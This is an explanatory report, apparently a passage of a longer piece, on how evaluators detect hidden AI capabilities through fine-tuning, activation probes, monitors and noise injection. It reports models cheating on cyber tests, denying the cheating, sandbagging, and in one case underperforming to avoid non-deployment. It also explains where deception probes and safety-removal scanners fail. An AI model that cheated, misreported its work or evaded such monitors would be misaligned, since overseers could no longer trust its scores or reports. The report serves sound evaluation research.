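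A cheat can also be evidence of a different ability. A model that breaks into the scoring system instead of writing the required program has shown some skill at breaking into systems, though not that it can write the program. Someone evaluating cyberattack skills should record the break-in as a finding, even though it doesn't count towards the score.

GPT-5.6 Sol is not an isolated case. In cybersecurity tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), models search a simulated computer system for a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model it examined tried to cheat some of the time. Some looked up solutions on the internet, and others attacked systems outside the exercise or probed the testing software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute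 tried to cheat* says that AISI tested five models and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, and AISI suggests that the details of a model's training matter more.

These figures count attempts to cheat, so they are not false-alarm rates for the tests. AISI reads the transcripts behind its published capability results by hand, and says that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated them. The counts come from an automated monitor that AISI repeatedly adjusted to reduce false positives. The monitor may still miss some cases, so AISI describes its rates as lower bounds. Such a monitor is another judge, but here misses matter most, because a successful cheat that it misses becomes a false alarm for capability.

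Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not consistently acknowledge the attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead with it.

A configuration error made one of AISI's tasks impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually set off a security alert by running code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's evaluation systems. Evaluators could deliberately include a few impossible tasks in a properly isolated environment. Any pass on such a task has to be the result of cheating or a scoring fault.

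## Fine-tuning a model to bring out what it can do

A prompt search can find only the abilities that some wording brings out, whereas fine-tuning changes the model's weights. An evaluator briefly trains the model on the task and retests it, hoping to remove whatever held the score down (an unfamiliar format, a habit of refusing, a deliberate lock) before the model has learned much. This requires more access than prompting and creates a new kind of false alarm, since the score may rise only because the model learned something from the training.

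### Learning from examples and learning from grades

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on demonstrations, which are questions paired with good answers, and adjusts its weights to make those answers more likely. For an ability beyond that of human experts, there may be no source of good answers to train on.

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to grade answers. The model writes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Automatic tests can grade a program that no available expert could have written. But the model has to succeed occasionally for training to have any successes to reinforce.

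Many versions of reinforcement learning also penalise the model for moving far from its original behaviour. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* gives the result that such training would reach if it worked perfectly:

$$q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; p_0(y \mid x)\; e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $p_0$ is the original model's probability of giving answer $y$ to question $x$, $R$ is the grade, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0 and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A model that was right once in 1,000 tries ends up right about 96% of the time, without being shown any answers. A model that was right once in a billion tries would still be right only about once in 45,000. In practice it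 would improve even less, because training uses only the attempts the model actually makes.

### How few examples unlock a locked model

Greenblatt and colleagues tried both kinds of training on their password-locked models without using the password. They then compared the new score with the one the password would have produced.

| Task | Problems | Model that they locked | Source of good answers | Demonstrations needed |
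|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | GPT-4 | Often one |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | GPT-4 | Often one |
| Explaining bugs in code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Reference explanations | Few, but the score stayed below the ceiling |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Answer key | A few hundred |

On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, while the multiple-choice test MMLU needed hundreds. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a long answer gives the model more information and is harder to memorise. The arithmetic supports this, since the answer to a four-option question carries at most two bits. Three hundred such answers therefore carry at most 600 bits, and one program of several hundred tokens can carry about as much.

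Fine-tuning in one area also unlocked performance in others. The experiments trained models on 512 demonstrations from one area, such as a branch of mathematics or a group of MMLU exam subjects, and tested them on the others. In mathematics, this worked as well as training on a mixture of all the branches. On MMLU, the results varied by subject. The effect mostly persisted when each area had its own password, though those locks were of poorer quality to begin with.

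The lock also spread to subjects that the builders had left out of the locking data. The model still underperformed on these subjects, and needed about as many demonstrations to recover as it did on the included ones. An evaluator therefore can't count on finding a subject that the lock doesn't cover.

In these experiments, the builders added the lock to a model that already had the ability, so the lock may be easy to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this with very small models (18 million parameters) on a toy task of chaining simple functions. Models that had the lock from the start of training could still be unlocked, but this took two to four times as much data. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may still be easier to unlock than models that sandbag because of goals of their own. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar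 and colleagues, 2026) reports building model organisms that resist elicitation better than earlier ones.

### When the training has nothing to work with

Poor demonstrations limit what supervised fine-tuning can recover. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model. The locked models then outperformed Llama 7B but often remained far below their full ability, and adding more of these answers did not close the gap. The researchers point out that this weakens tests such as Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

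Even good demonstrations can fail if the model can't imitate them well, which is probably why the model fell short on explaining bugs. When the experimenters replaced the reference explanations with ones from the strong model that the lock was hiding, the score nearly reached the ceiling.

The main reinforcement learning method was expert iteration. In each round, the model wrote one answer to each of 640 problems, and the experimenters trained it on the 64 best answers. They repeated this for 50 rounds. If a model is right 10% of the time, a round yields about 64 right answers, enough to fill the training set. At 1%, a round yields about six, and randomly chosen wrong answers fill the other 58 places. At 0.1%, more than half of rounds would yield no right answers.

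Reinforcement learning recovered most of the lost performance on writing programs and explaining bugs. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which almost never finds a correct solution. A model locked to produce random text had no successes to reinforce. A little supervised training on middling answers beforehand often helped, because the model then succeeded some of the time.

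Even the weak starting points in these experiments may have made the hidden abilities easier to bring out, because the builders had made sure that the locked models at least attempted the task. A model with a naturally hidden ability might show no sign of such an attempt in its ordinary answers.

Training can also go wrong when the grader is inaccurate. In a variation on the programming task, the experimenters replaced the pass-or-fail grade with GPT-3.5's rating of each program. The models learned faster at first but later got worse, even as their grades kept rising, because the programs with the highest grades were not always correct.

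If even reinforcement learning fails to bring out a dangerous ability, that strengthens the case that the model is safe. However, *Exploration Hacking* (2026) warns that a model which recognises the purpose of the training may conceal its ability while being trained.

### Training an open model as an attacker would

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call this malicious fine-tuning. They assumed a technically skilled attacker with a computing budget of over a million dollars, enough to do a lot of further training but not to build such a model from scratch. They trained the model with reinforcement learning, using the same software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

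One stage of training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same. The researchers then trained the model to be more capable in biology and computer intrusion. They gave it a web browser and specialist questions for biology, and a terminal and 264 "capture the flag" exercises for computer intrusion. In each exercise, the model had to break into a system to find a hidden string.

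Biology scores rose a great deal, mostly because the model stopped refusing and had a browser. On one test of long written answers about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score did not measure what it knew. The retrained model beat human experts, who score about 20% on that test. On finding errors in laboratory protocols, a task the released model did not refuse, the retrained model still fell short of the experts, even though the researchers had built extra training data for that skill.

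The intrusion training achieved little. The original model had never refused these exercises, so there were no refusals to remove. Its score on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error. On five larger simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The retrained model did not try its browser in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most of its failures were general, such as misjudging time limits or abandoning a good approach too soon. The researchers also tried supervised training and two ways of choosing among several attempts, but none of these added more than four percentage points.

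OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with its o3 model, which it had already placed below its "High" capability level. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and trailed it on the rest. The two models scored about the same on outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio. OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field.

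This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, but fine-tuning can still fail to bring out a dangerous capability. Wallace and colleagues say that their training sets were small and included no real undiscovered software flaws, and that their tools were basic. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the model's original training text, and an attacker could train the model further on such text.

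METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. It asked OpenAI to show how many failures came from refusal rather than inability, and OpenAI published results for a model version trained only not to refuse. METR also asked for more checks on the protocol test. An earlier version of that test had overstated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models.

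OpenAI did not publish clear criteria for High capability. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not say what they were. Outsiders can therefore see that the retrained model was roughly comparable to o3 or below it, but not how far either model was from the High threshold.

### Did training reveal the ability or teach it?

Suppose a model scores 40% on a test, then 58% after training on 200 good answers. The extra 18 points might come from an ability the model already had, something it has just learned, or better formatting of its answers. Only the first could support a claim that the model was hiding an ability, and with an ordinary model, nobody has a password that would show whether the ability was there before training.

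The line between revealing an ability and teaching one is blurry. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* bases it on what the original model can practically produce in a limited number of attempts. A model that gets each step of a five-step task right 10% of the time will complete the whole task about once in 100,000 attempts. If training then makes the model reliable, it has revealed an ability if the limit was a million attempts, but taught one if the limit was a thousand. The paper acknowledges that its boundary depends on the number of attempts allowed and has no single correct estimate.

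This suggests sampling the model many times before fine-tuning it. If it already writes a working program in one attempt out of 200, fine-tuning has probably made an existing ability more reliable. The check is useless for multiple-choice questions, because a model guessing at random among four options has a 99% chance of picking the right one at least once in 16 attempts.

**The number of examples** needed is a more general clue to whether fine-tuning brought out an ability or taught it. Donoway and colleagues explain why one example can be enough to bring out an ability the model already has. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reasonably reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". It can already give all three kinds of reply, so it only has to learn from the example which kind the questioner wants. A model that could not add would learn only one sum from the same example.

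The researchers also ran an experiment in which they knew which models had the relevant skill. They first taught some models a skill, such as multiplication, and then trained them on a task that used it. These models needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information to learn the task than models without the skill. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper, reports the same broad pattern across several model families and kinds of task. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one.

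Evaluators can also limit how many parameters they train, rather than how many examples they use. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, from 2025, reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. A hundred 32-bit parameters hold at most 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text, which might be enough for a formatting rule but is hardly enough for the contents of a chemistry course.

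The number of examples a model needs during fine-tuning doesn't reliably show whether the training revealed an existing ability or taught a new one. The locked MMLU models certainly had the hidden knowledge, yet they needed hundreds of demonstrations to recover it. A model can also learn something new, such as an answer format, from very few examples.

In some of these cases, **the speed of the gain** helps show whether training brought out an existing ability or taught a new one. If a task depends on 50 separate facts, it takes about 225 randomly chosen examples for every fact to come up at least once, so a model that reaches its full score after three examples can't have learned all the facts from them. Donoway and colleagues predict that the average information gained per example falls from the start when training brings out an existing ability, but can rise at first when it teaches a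 new one, as the model begins to combine what it has learned. They advise scoring only the answer, not the wording around it, so that the measure leaves out early gains from learning the format. Their measure so far covers only supervised fine-tuning, while OpenAI's study relied mainly on reinforcement learning.

**Transfer to untrained tasks** can be stronger evidence, because a model can't learn facts from examples that don't contain them. If a model trains on mathematics and then answers many more biology questions correctly, its knowledge of biology must have come from somewhere else. The improvement may still have an innocent cause, since habits such as working step by step or finishing with a clear answer help in every subject. A lack of transfer proves little, because training the locked MMLU models in one subject did not always fully unlock the others, even though the knowledge was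 there.

Evaluators can also train on bad answers as a check. Greenblatt and colleagues used a few answers from the weak models that the locks imitated, and scores rose on two of the four tasks. Mostly wrong answers teach a subject poorly, so the training had probably disturbed the lock. The effect was small, and strongest when the model went over the answers four times as often as it did with good demonstrations, so it accounts for little of the main result. A similar control is to shuffle the correct answers among the questions. If the score rises about as much with shuffled answers as with correct ones, the content of the answers did not cause the rise.

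### Comparing the suspect with a reference model

All of these clues are easier to interpret alongside an honest reference model fine-tuned on the same examples. If the suspect model gains 18 points and the reference model gains 10, ordinary effects of training could account for 10 of the suspect's points, which leaves 8 to explain.

The 8 points also have a margin of error. If a share $u$ of the $n$ test questions goes from wrong to right after training, and a share $d$ goes from right to wrong, the gain is $u - d$ and its standard error is

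$$\sqrt{\frac{u + d - (u - d)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that the test has 100 questions. The suspect gets 26 newly right and 8 newly wrong, and the reference gets 18 newly right and 8 newly wrong. The standard errors of the two gains are 5.5 and 5.0 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{5.5^2 + 5.0^2} \approx 7.5$$

The excess is therefore 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −7 to 23 and a p-value of about 0.28. Two honest models could easily differ by this much. If both models answer the same questions, their gains may be correlated, and an evaluator can then reduce the error by comparing them question by question.

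With 1,000 questions and the same proportions, the standard error falls to 2.4 points and the interval runs from about 3 to 13. That looks convincing, but it covers only luck in the questions. Training has luck of its own, since a different choice or order of examples produces a somewhat different model. Greenblatt and colleagues ran their experiments with three random seeds for this reason. If repeated training runs vary with a standard deviation of 4 points for each model, the picture changes:

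| Questions | Training runs per model | Standard error of the excess | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 9.4 points | −10 to 26 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 6.1 points | −4 to 20 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 3.5 points | 1 to 15 |

After the first thousand questions, more questions would hardly help. The evaluator has to train both models again.

Repeating the experiment doesn't correct for a badly chosen reference. Suppose the suspect went from 40% to 58%, while the honest reference went from 80% to 90%. The suspect gained 8 points more, but it removed only 30% of its errors, while the reference removed half. By that measure the reference improved more, and the 8-point excess is not evidence that the suspect was hiding ability. A reference that had already learned the answer format would have less to gain from the training, which could also make an ordinary suspect look as if it had been hiding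 ability.

It is better to compare a suspect model with several honest models than with one. Suppose that five honest models gain 10 points on average from fine-tuning, with a standard deviation of 6. Allowing for the small sample, about one honest model in seven would gain 18 points or more, so an 18-point gain by the suspect is only weak evidence of a hidden capability.

OpenAI's study tested whether cutting the amount of biology text in gpt-oss's original training by about half had made the model worse at biology. The researchers compared it with o4-mini, which had similar scores on general benchmarks but had not had the same cut, and gave both models the same training against refusals. The two models then did about equally well on biology. Without that training, differences in how often each model refused could have hidden the effect of the cut.

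The same study compared the retrained gpt-oss with other companies' open models, which had not had this training, so the comparison exaggerates gpt-oss's lead. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this, but the error was cautious for their purpose, because they wanted to show that the release added little to what attackers already had. A reference model without the same training would be useless to an evaluator looking for concealment, because any gain from retraining would be treated as evidence that the tested model had hidden its abilities.

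The hardest part is finding a reference model that is known not to be hiding abilities. A developer may have an earlier version of the suspect model, with the same size and most of the same training, but that version may be hiding abilities too. If it is, the reference's gain will be too large, and the comparison may miss a hidden ability in the suspect. Even if the suspect reliably gains 8 points more than the reference, the training may have taught it the ability rather than revealed it, because the suspect may simply learn faster. The evaluator can check by training both models on only a handful of examples, and by testing both on subjects that the examples did not cover.

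### When anyone can train the model

If a company keeps a model on its own servers and does not let customers fine-tune it, customers can use only the abilities that prompts bring out. One lucky prompt may be enough to bring out an ability that the evaluator's fine-tuning merely revealed, but customers cannot use an ability that the fine-tuning had to teach.

Once a model's weights are public, anyone with the hardware can repeat the evaluator's training. If training on 200 examples makes a harmless model dangerous, the danger is the same whether the training revealed an existing ability or taught a new one. For a model with public weights, the score after training is therefore the one to report.

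The distinction still affects the cost of an attack. Very little data and computing power may be enough to bring out an existing ability, as Donoway and colleagues note, which puts it within reach of people with few resources. OpenAI's imagined attacker had more than a million dollars to spend. A developer would have a much better idea of who could misuse the model from scores after one demonstration, a few hundred demonstrations and a large training run than from the final score alone.

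The attacker also doesn't have to pay for all of the training, because they could start from weights that someone else has already retrained. METR notes that OpenAI's definition left out the case of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights.

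## Reading and disturbing a model's internal activity

Evaluators who use prompting or fine-tuning judge a model by its answers. With access to the weights, they can also record the model's activations, which are the numbers each layer of the network computes for each token. They can then train a probe, a small classifier that uses the activations to predict something about the text, such as whether the model is lying in it. Evaluators can also disturb the network by adding noise or switching parts of it off, and see whether its test score goes up.

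### How a linear probe works

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe and test a deception probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published in 2025. The method starts with about 200 short factual statements, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal. The experimenters feed each statement to the model twice as the model's own reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The reply has the same words both times, so any difference in the activations must come from the instruction.

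They record the activations at one layer, which was layer 20 in the main experiments on Gemma 2 9B, a nine-billion-parameter model. They leave out the last five tokens of each reply, so that the probe can't learn to recognise whether the finished statement is true. Each remaining token gives a list of several thousand numbers, $h_t$. Logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a classifier, then finds the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that best separate the honest cases from the deceptive ones. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and a new text of $T$ tokens gets the average score along it:

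$$s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(w \cdot h_t + b\right)$$

To turn the score into an alarm, the evaluator runs the probe on texts known to be harmless and picks a threshold that only a small share of their scores exceed. For a false-alarm rate of 1% on 1,000 harmless texts, the threshold goes between the tenth and eleventh highest scores.

Many papers skip this step and report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive text scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many deceptive texts when the false-alarm rate must be low. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, a probe with an AUROC of 0.96 catches about 56% of deceptive texts at a 1% false-alarm rate, and 27% at 0.1%.

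*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested them on transcripts in which the model concealed insider trading or underperformed on safety tests. Natarajan and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.96 on both kinds of transcript, but the probes sometimes fired on completely honest responses.

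The recipe did much worse on Gemma 2 9B. Its average AUROC over ten sets of deceptive and honest transcripts was 0.689. On sandbagging it was 0.518, barely better than chance. On a set where models lie under pressure about facts they know, it was 0.374, so the lies tended to score lower than the honest answers. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes to find out what affected performance. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation, and the choice of layer explained only 2.7%.

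Probes trained on examples from a test set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations therefore differed between honest and deceptive answers, but the probe trained on simple facts had learned a direction that often failed to separate them on the test sets. An evaluator looking for an unknown kind of concealment has no examples of it to train a probe on.

### What a positive score shows

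A high score from this probe shows that the activations resemble those that follow an instruction to deceive, not that the model is deceiving anyone. Natarajan and colleagues cite follow-up work in which such probes flagged fiction and role-play, perhaps because the probes had learned to separate factual writing from creative writing. A model that writes a villain's lines has to represent deception in some way, even though it isn't deceiving the user.

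A score of this kind is even weaker evidence of capability. A probe could show that a model's activations distinguish questions about nerve agents from questions about fertiliser even if the model could answer neither. To show capability or concealment, the evaluator still needs evidence from the model's performance.

Even the modest claim that a model represents something can be a false alarm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. The paper describes a similar test on BERT, an early language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. A probe on this network's activations still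 predicted better than chance whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative.

The random network had learned nothing about films, but different words still produced different activations in it, so the probe itself could learn that the activations for "awful" tend to come with bad reviews. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights, and treating a finding as evidence about training only if the trained network does clearly better.

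Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised another check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, another early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might always count as a verb, and trained the same kinds of probe on those tags. ELMo can't have learned the random tags, so any accuracy above chance on them measures how much the probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between accuracy on the real tags and accuracy on the random ones selectivity.

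| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network (one hidden layer) | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The neural network was 0.1 points better on the real task, but it could also memorise almost anything, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that it makes each word easier to identify.

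*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random control task is nothing like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible probe just memorises each word's tag. The objection is fair, so a control should match the shortcut the evaluator is worried about.

A newer paper that does this well, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning lead to success when researchers copy them into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the paper's main layers beat this control, by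 an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. A deception probe's obvious shortcut is to recognise the subject of the text. To test for this, an evaluator could give each subject a random label, train a second probe on those labels and test it on new texts about the same subjects. If the second probe did nearly as well as the real one, the real one might be recognising subjects too.

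### Setting the alarm

A lie may take up only a few words of a long answer, so it seems sensible to raise the alarm whenever any single token scores above the threshold. Suppose that a harmless token does so 0.1% of the time, and that the tokens are independent. The chance that a harmless text of 1,000 tokens sets off the alarm is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

A detector with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 tokens therefore flags 63% of harmless texts that are 1,000 tokens long. It would flag just under 10% of harmless texts at 100 tokens and practically all of them at 10,000. To flag only 1% of harmless 1,000-token texts, its false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000 tokens.

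In real text, neighbouring tokens tend to score alike, so their scores are not independent. If false alarms came in bursts of ten tokens, the same rate per token would flag only about 10% of the texts. To account for this effect without guessing its strength, the evaluator can record the highest token score in each of many harmless texts and set the threshold so that only 1% of these maximum scores exceed it. The harmless texts need to be about as long as the ones the evaluator will test.

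With a properly set threshold, the any-token alarm can work better than an alarm based on the average score. Suppose that harmless token scores are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and that a 20-token lie in a 1,000-token text raises the scores of its own tokens by 3. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per text, the any-token alarm catches the lie about 89% of the time. The average score rises by only 0.06, so an alarm based on it catches the lie about a third of the time. If deception instead raises every token's score by 0.1, the average-score alarm catches it 80% of the time and the any-token alarm less than 2%. The evaluator has to decide in advance whether to look for concentrated or spread-out signs of deception, or use both alarms and allow for the extra false alarms.

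The choice of harmless text matters at least as much. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested 38 monitors on 15 open models. The monitors read a model's activations to spot harmful requests, including ones that the model would go on to answer. Every monitor was nearly perfect on held-out prompts of the kind used for training, with an AUROC of at least 0.998. They then tested the monitors on 2,248 prompts reworded so that harmful requests looked respectable and harmless ones looked dangerous.

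A monitor can catch more harmful prompts simply by flagging more prompts overall, so the researchers compared each monitor with the model's own refusals at the same false-alarm rate. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many of the 536 harmless prompts as the model had refused (about 4.5% for the typical model), then counted how many harmful prompts it caught.

| Detector | Harmful prompts caught (median over models) |
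|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Latent Guard, a published monitor, read at the end of the request | 23% |
| Linear probe, read at the end of the request | 31% |
| Classifier that uses only the text of the request | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 40% |
| Latent Guard, read just before the reply | 44% |

The linear probe used the model's internal activity but did no better than a classifier that used only the text. The apparent success in the last row comes from activations that already reflect the model's decision about whether to refuse. When Mishra and colleagues compared models that disagreed on whether to refuse the same prompts, the reading just before the reply matched each model's own choice, while the reading at the end of the request mostly did not.

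A monitor that copies the model's decision about whether to refuse can still catch more harmful requests than the model visibly refuses, because it also detects near-refusals. These seem to account for many of the extra catches. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that an automatic phrase search had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help, and most of the others hedged, left out the harmful part or refused in unusual words. The monitor also flagged some requests that the model answered in full. But it will tend to give low scores to requests the model is entirely willing to answer, which are the ones where an independent monitor would be most useful.

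The thresholds also depended on which harmless prompts were used to set them. When Mishra and colleagues used only harmless requests with alarming words, such as a plan to "assassinate procrastination", a probe trained on 2,000 examples of each class caught 47 percentage points more harmful prompts than the models' own refusals did. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, while the models refused only 4% of such requests. An evaluator who tested only the first kind of harmless request would have missed these false alarms and overrated the probe.

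### Choosing among layers and probes

A model has dozens of layers, and each one can support many different probes. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly found a direction that separated deceptive arguments from honest ones, removed it from the activations and searched again. They found 20 such directions in a model with three billion parameters and nearly 100 in some larger ones. If an evaluator ran 100 independent probes on an honest model, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one alarm would again be 63%. Probes on the same model are usually correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but an evaluator can't calculate it from the 1% rate alone.

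Picking the best probe inflates its measured performance, just as picking the best prompt does. If 23 probes no better than chance were each tested on 100 honest and 100 deceptive texts, each AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.04, and the best of the 23 would average about 0.58. Natarajan and colleagues found that a single probe chosen on separate data averaged 0.721 over their ten sets, while choosing the best probe for each set after seeing the results gave 0.797. They describe the second figure as a ceiling, and some of the difference must be luck. Some of it is probably a real improvement, because matched probes also often beat the general one on artificial data where the researchers knew the type of deception beforehand.

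The problem is worse with sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into thousands of separate features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies a formal correction to such a search and reports 129 features, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries. Even a feature that passes may not do what its label suggests. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), features labeled "deception" failed to prevent clear cases of strategic lying.

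*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) is a practical example of the trouble with layers. It describes a scanner that tries to detect whether someone has removed a model's safety training. For each of three safety concepts, the scanner uses 16 pairs of prompts, such as a question about building a bomb at home and the same question about a birdhouse. It takes the difference between the average activations of the two groups of prompts as a direction, and measures how many standard deviations apart the groups lie along that direction. It does this at several layers and keeps the largest separation. A model passes if that separation is above 3.5.

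Measuring the separation on the same prompts that defined the direction makes it too large. If the activations were pure noise, spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, $n$ prompts in each group would give a separation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}}$$

With 16 prompts in each group, noise in 98 dimensions would be enough to produce a score of 3.5. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, and two models with no safety training scored below 0.7, so the bias was evidently not that severe in practice. But the scanner gave one ordinary model a score of 8.37, above the 95% interval (3.64 to 7.95) that Messenger got by resampling the prompts. He recommends using the lower end of the interval instead. That would be safer, but four of the six ordinary models that had passed would then fail.

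Messenger tested the scanner on each of 14 models, using thresholds set on the other 13, and the scanner classified 10 correctly. With so few models, the 95% interval for this accuracy runs from about 42% to 92%. The most interesting miss was a version of Gemma 2 9B altered to stop it refusing requests. It complied with all 20 harmful requests in a test set, but the scanner passed it with a separation of 4.54.

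Messenger checked 30 layers of the altered model and the original, but their lowest scores did not reliably separate them. Both models scored below the passing mark of 3.5 at two layers. At the shallowest layer, the altered model scored 3.12 and the original 3.21. A rule that failed any model with a score below 3.5 at any layer would have flagged both, including the clean original. A threshold of 3.15 would have separated them, but it could only have been chosen after seeing both results, and the uncertainty in each score is many times larger than the gap between them.

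The scanner's second test helps by comparing a model's direction with that of a trusted original. It requires a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. Messenger counts the altered Gemma as caught because the similarity fell as low as 0.70 at some layers. But at the layer the scanner had chosen, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation had shrunk by about 15%, within the permitted 20%. The model would have passed on those figures alone. A second altered model, based on Llama, passed the first test at every layer and also kept its original direction. It complied with 97% of harmful requests, so asking it some harmful questions would have been far more informative than the scan.

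### Adding noise to the weights

Unlike probing, noise injection changes the network's weights, at random, and then retests the model. Training has adjusted the weights to produce good answers, so a random change is much more likely to make those answers worse than better. As the noise gets stronger, an honest model's score should stay level for a while and then fall.

A concealing model has an ability and a mechanism that suppresses it, and noise can damage both. If the mechanism is more fragile, some strength of noise will break it while leaving most of the ability intact. A model that could answer 80% of the questions correctly but scores only 30% might then score 70%, because the noise stops the concealment but reduces the ability by ten points. If the ability is more fragile, the score only falls and the evaluator misses the concealment.

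Noise has an advantage over fine-tuning because it contains no information about the task, so it can't teach a model chemistry. The evaluator does add a little information by selecting the noise that worked best, but choosing one of 500 runs conveys at most $\log_2 500 \approx 9$ bits.

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, introduced the method as a test for sandbagging. They added normally distributed noise to the weights, and raised its standard deviation from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001. They repeated the sweep with five different random draws, which makes about 500 altered versions of each model. Their measure was the improvement ratio

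$$\phi = \frac{m}{b}$$

where $b$ is the score without noise and $m$ is the best score that any altered version achieved. Most of their sandbagging models were ordinary ones with an instruction to underperform, and two were password-locked. For one further test they used Mistral Large, a model with over 100 billion parameters, without any instruction to underperform. It read a developer's note which indicated that it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics.

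| Model and test | Source of the underperformance | Ratio when honest | Ratio when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Instruction | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | Instruction | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek 7B, school mathematics | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral-7B, hazardous knowledge | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| Mistral Large, school mathematics | Incentive only | 1.08 | 1.52 |

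Mistral Large answered 20 of 30 questions correctly, while its two best noisy versions answered all 30. These versions also no longer mentioned the developer's note in their written reasoning. In the honest version of this test, the note said that the model would not be deployed if it did *badly*. This is a good control because the task and the amount of distracting text hardly change.

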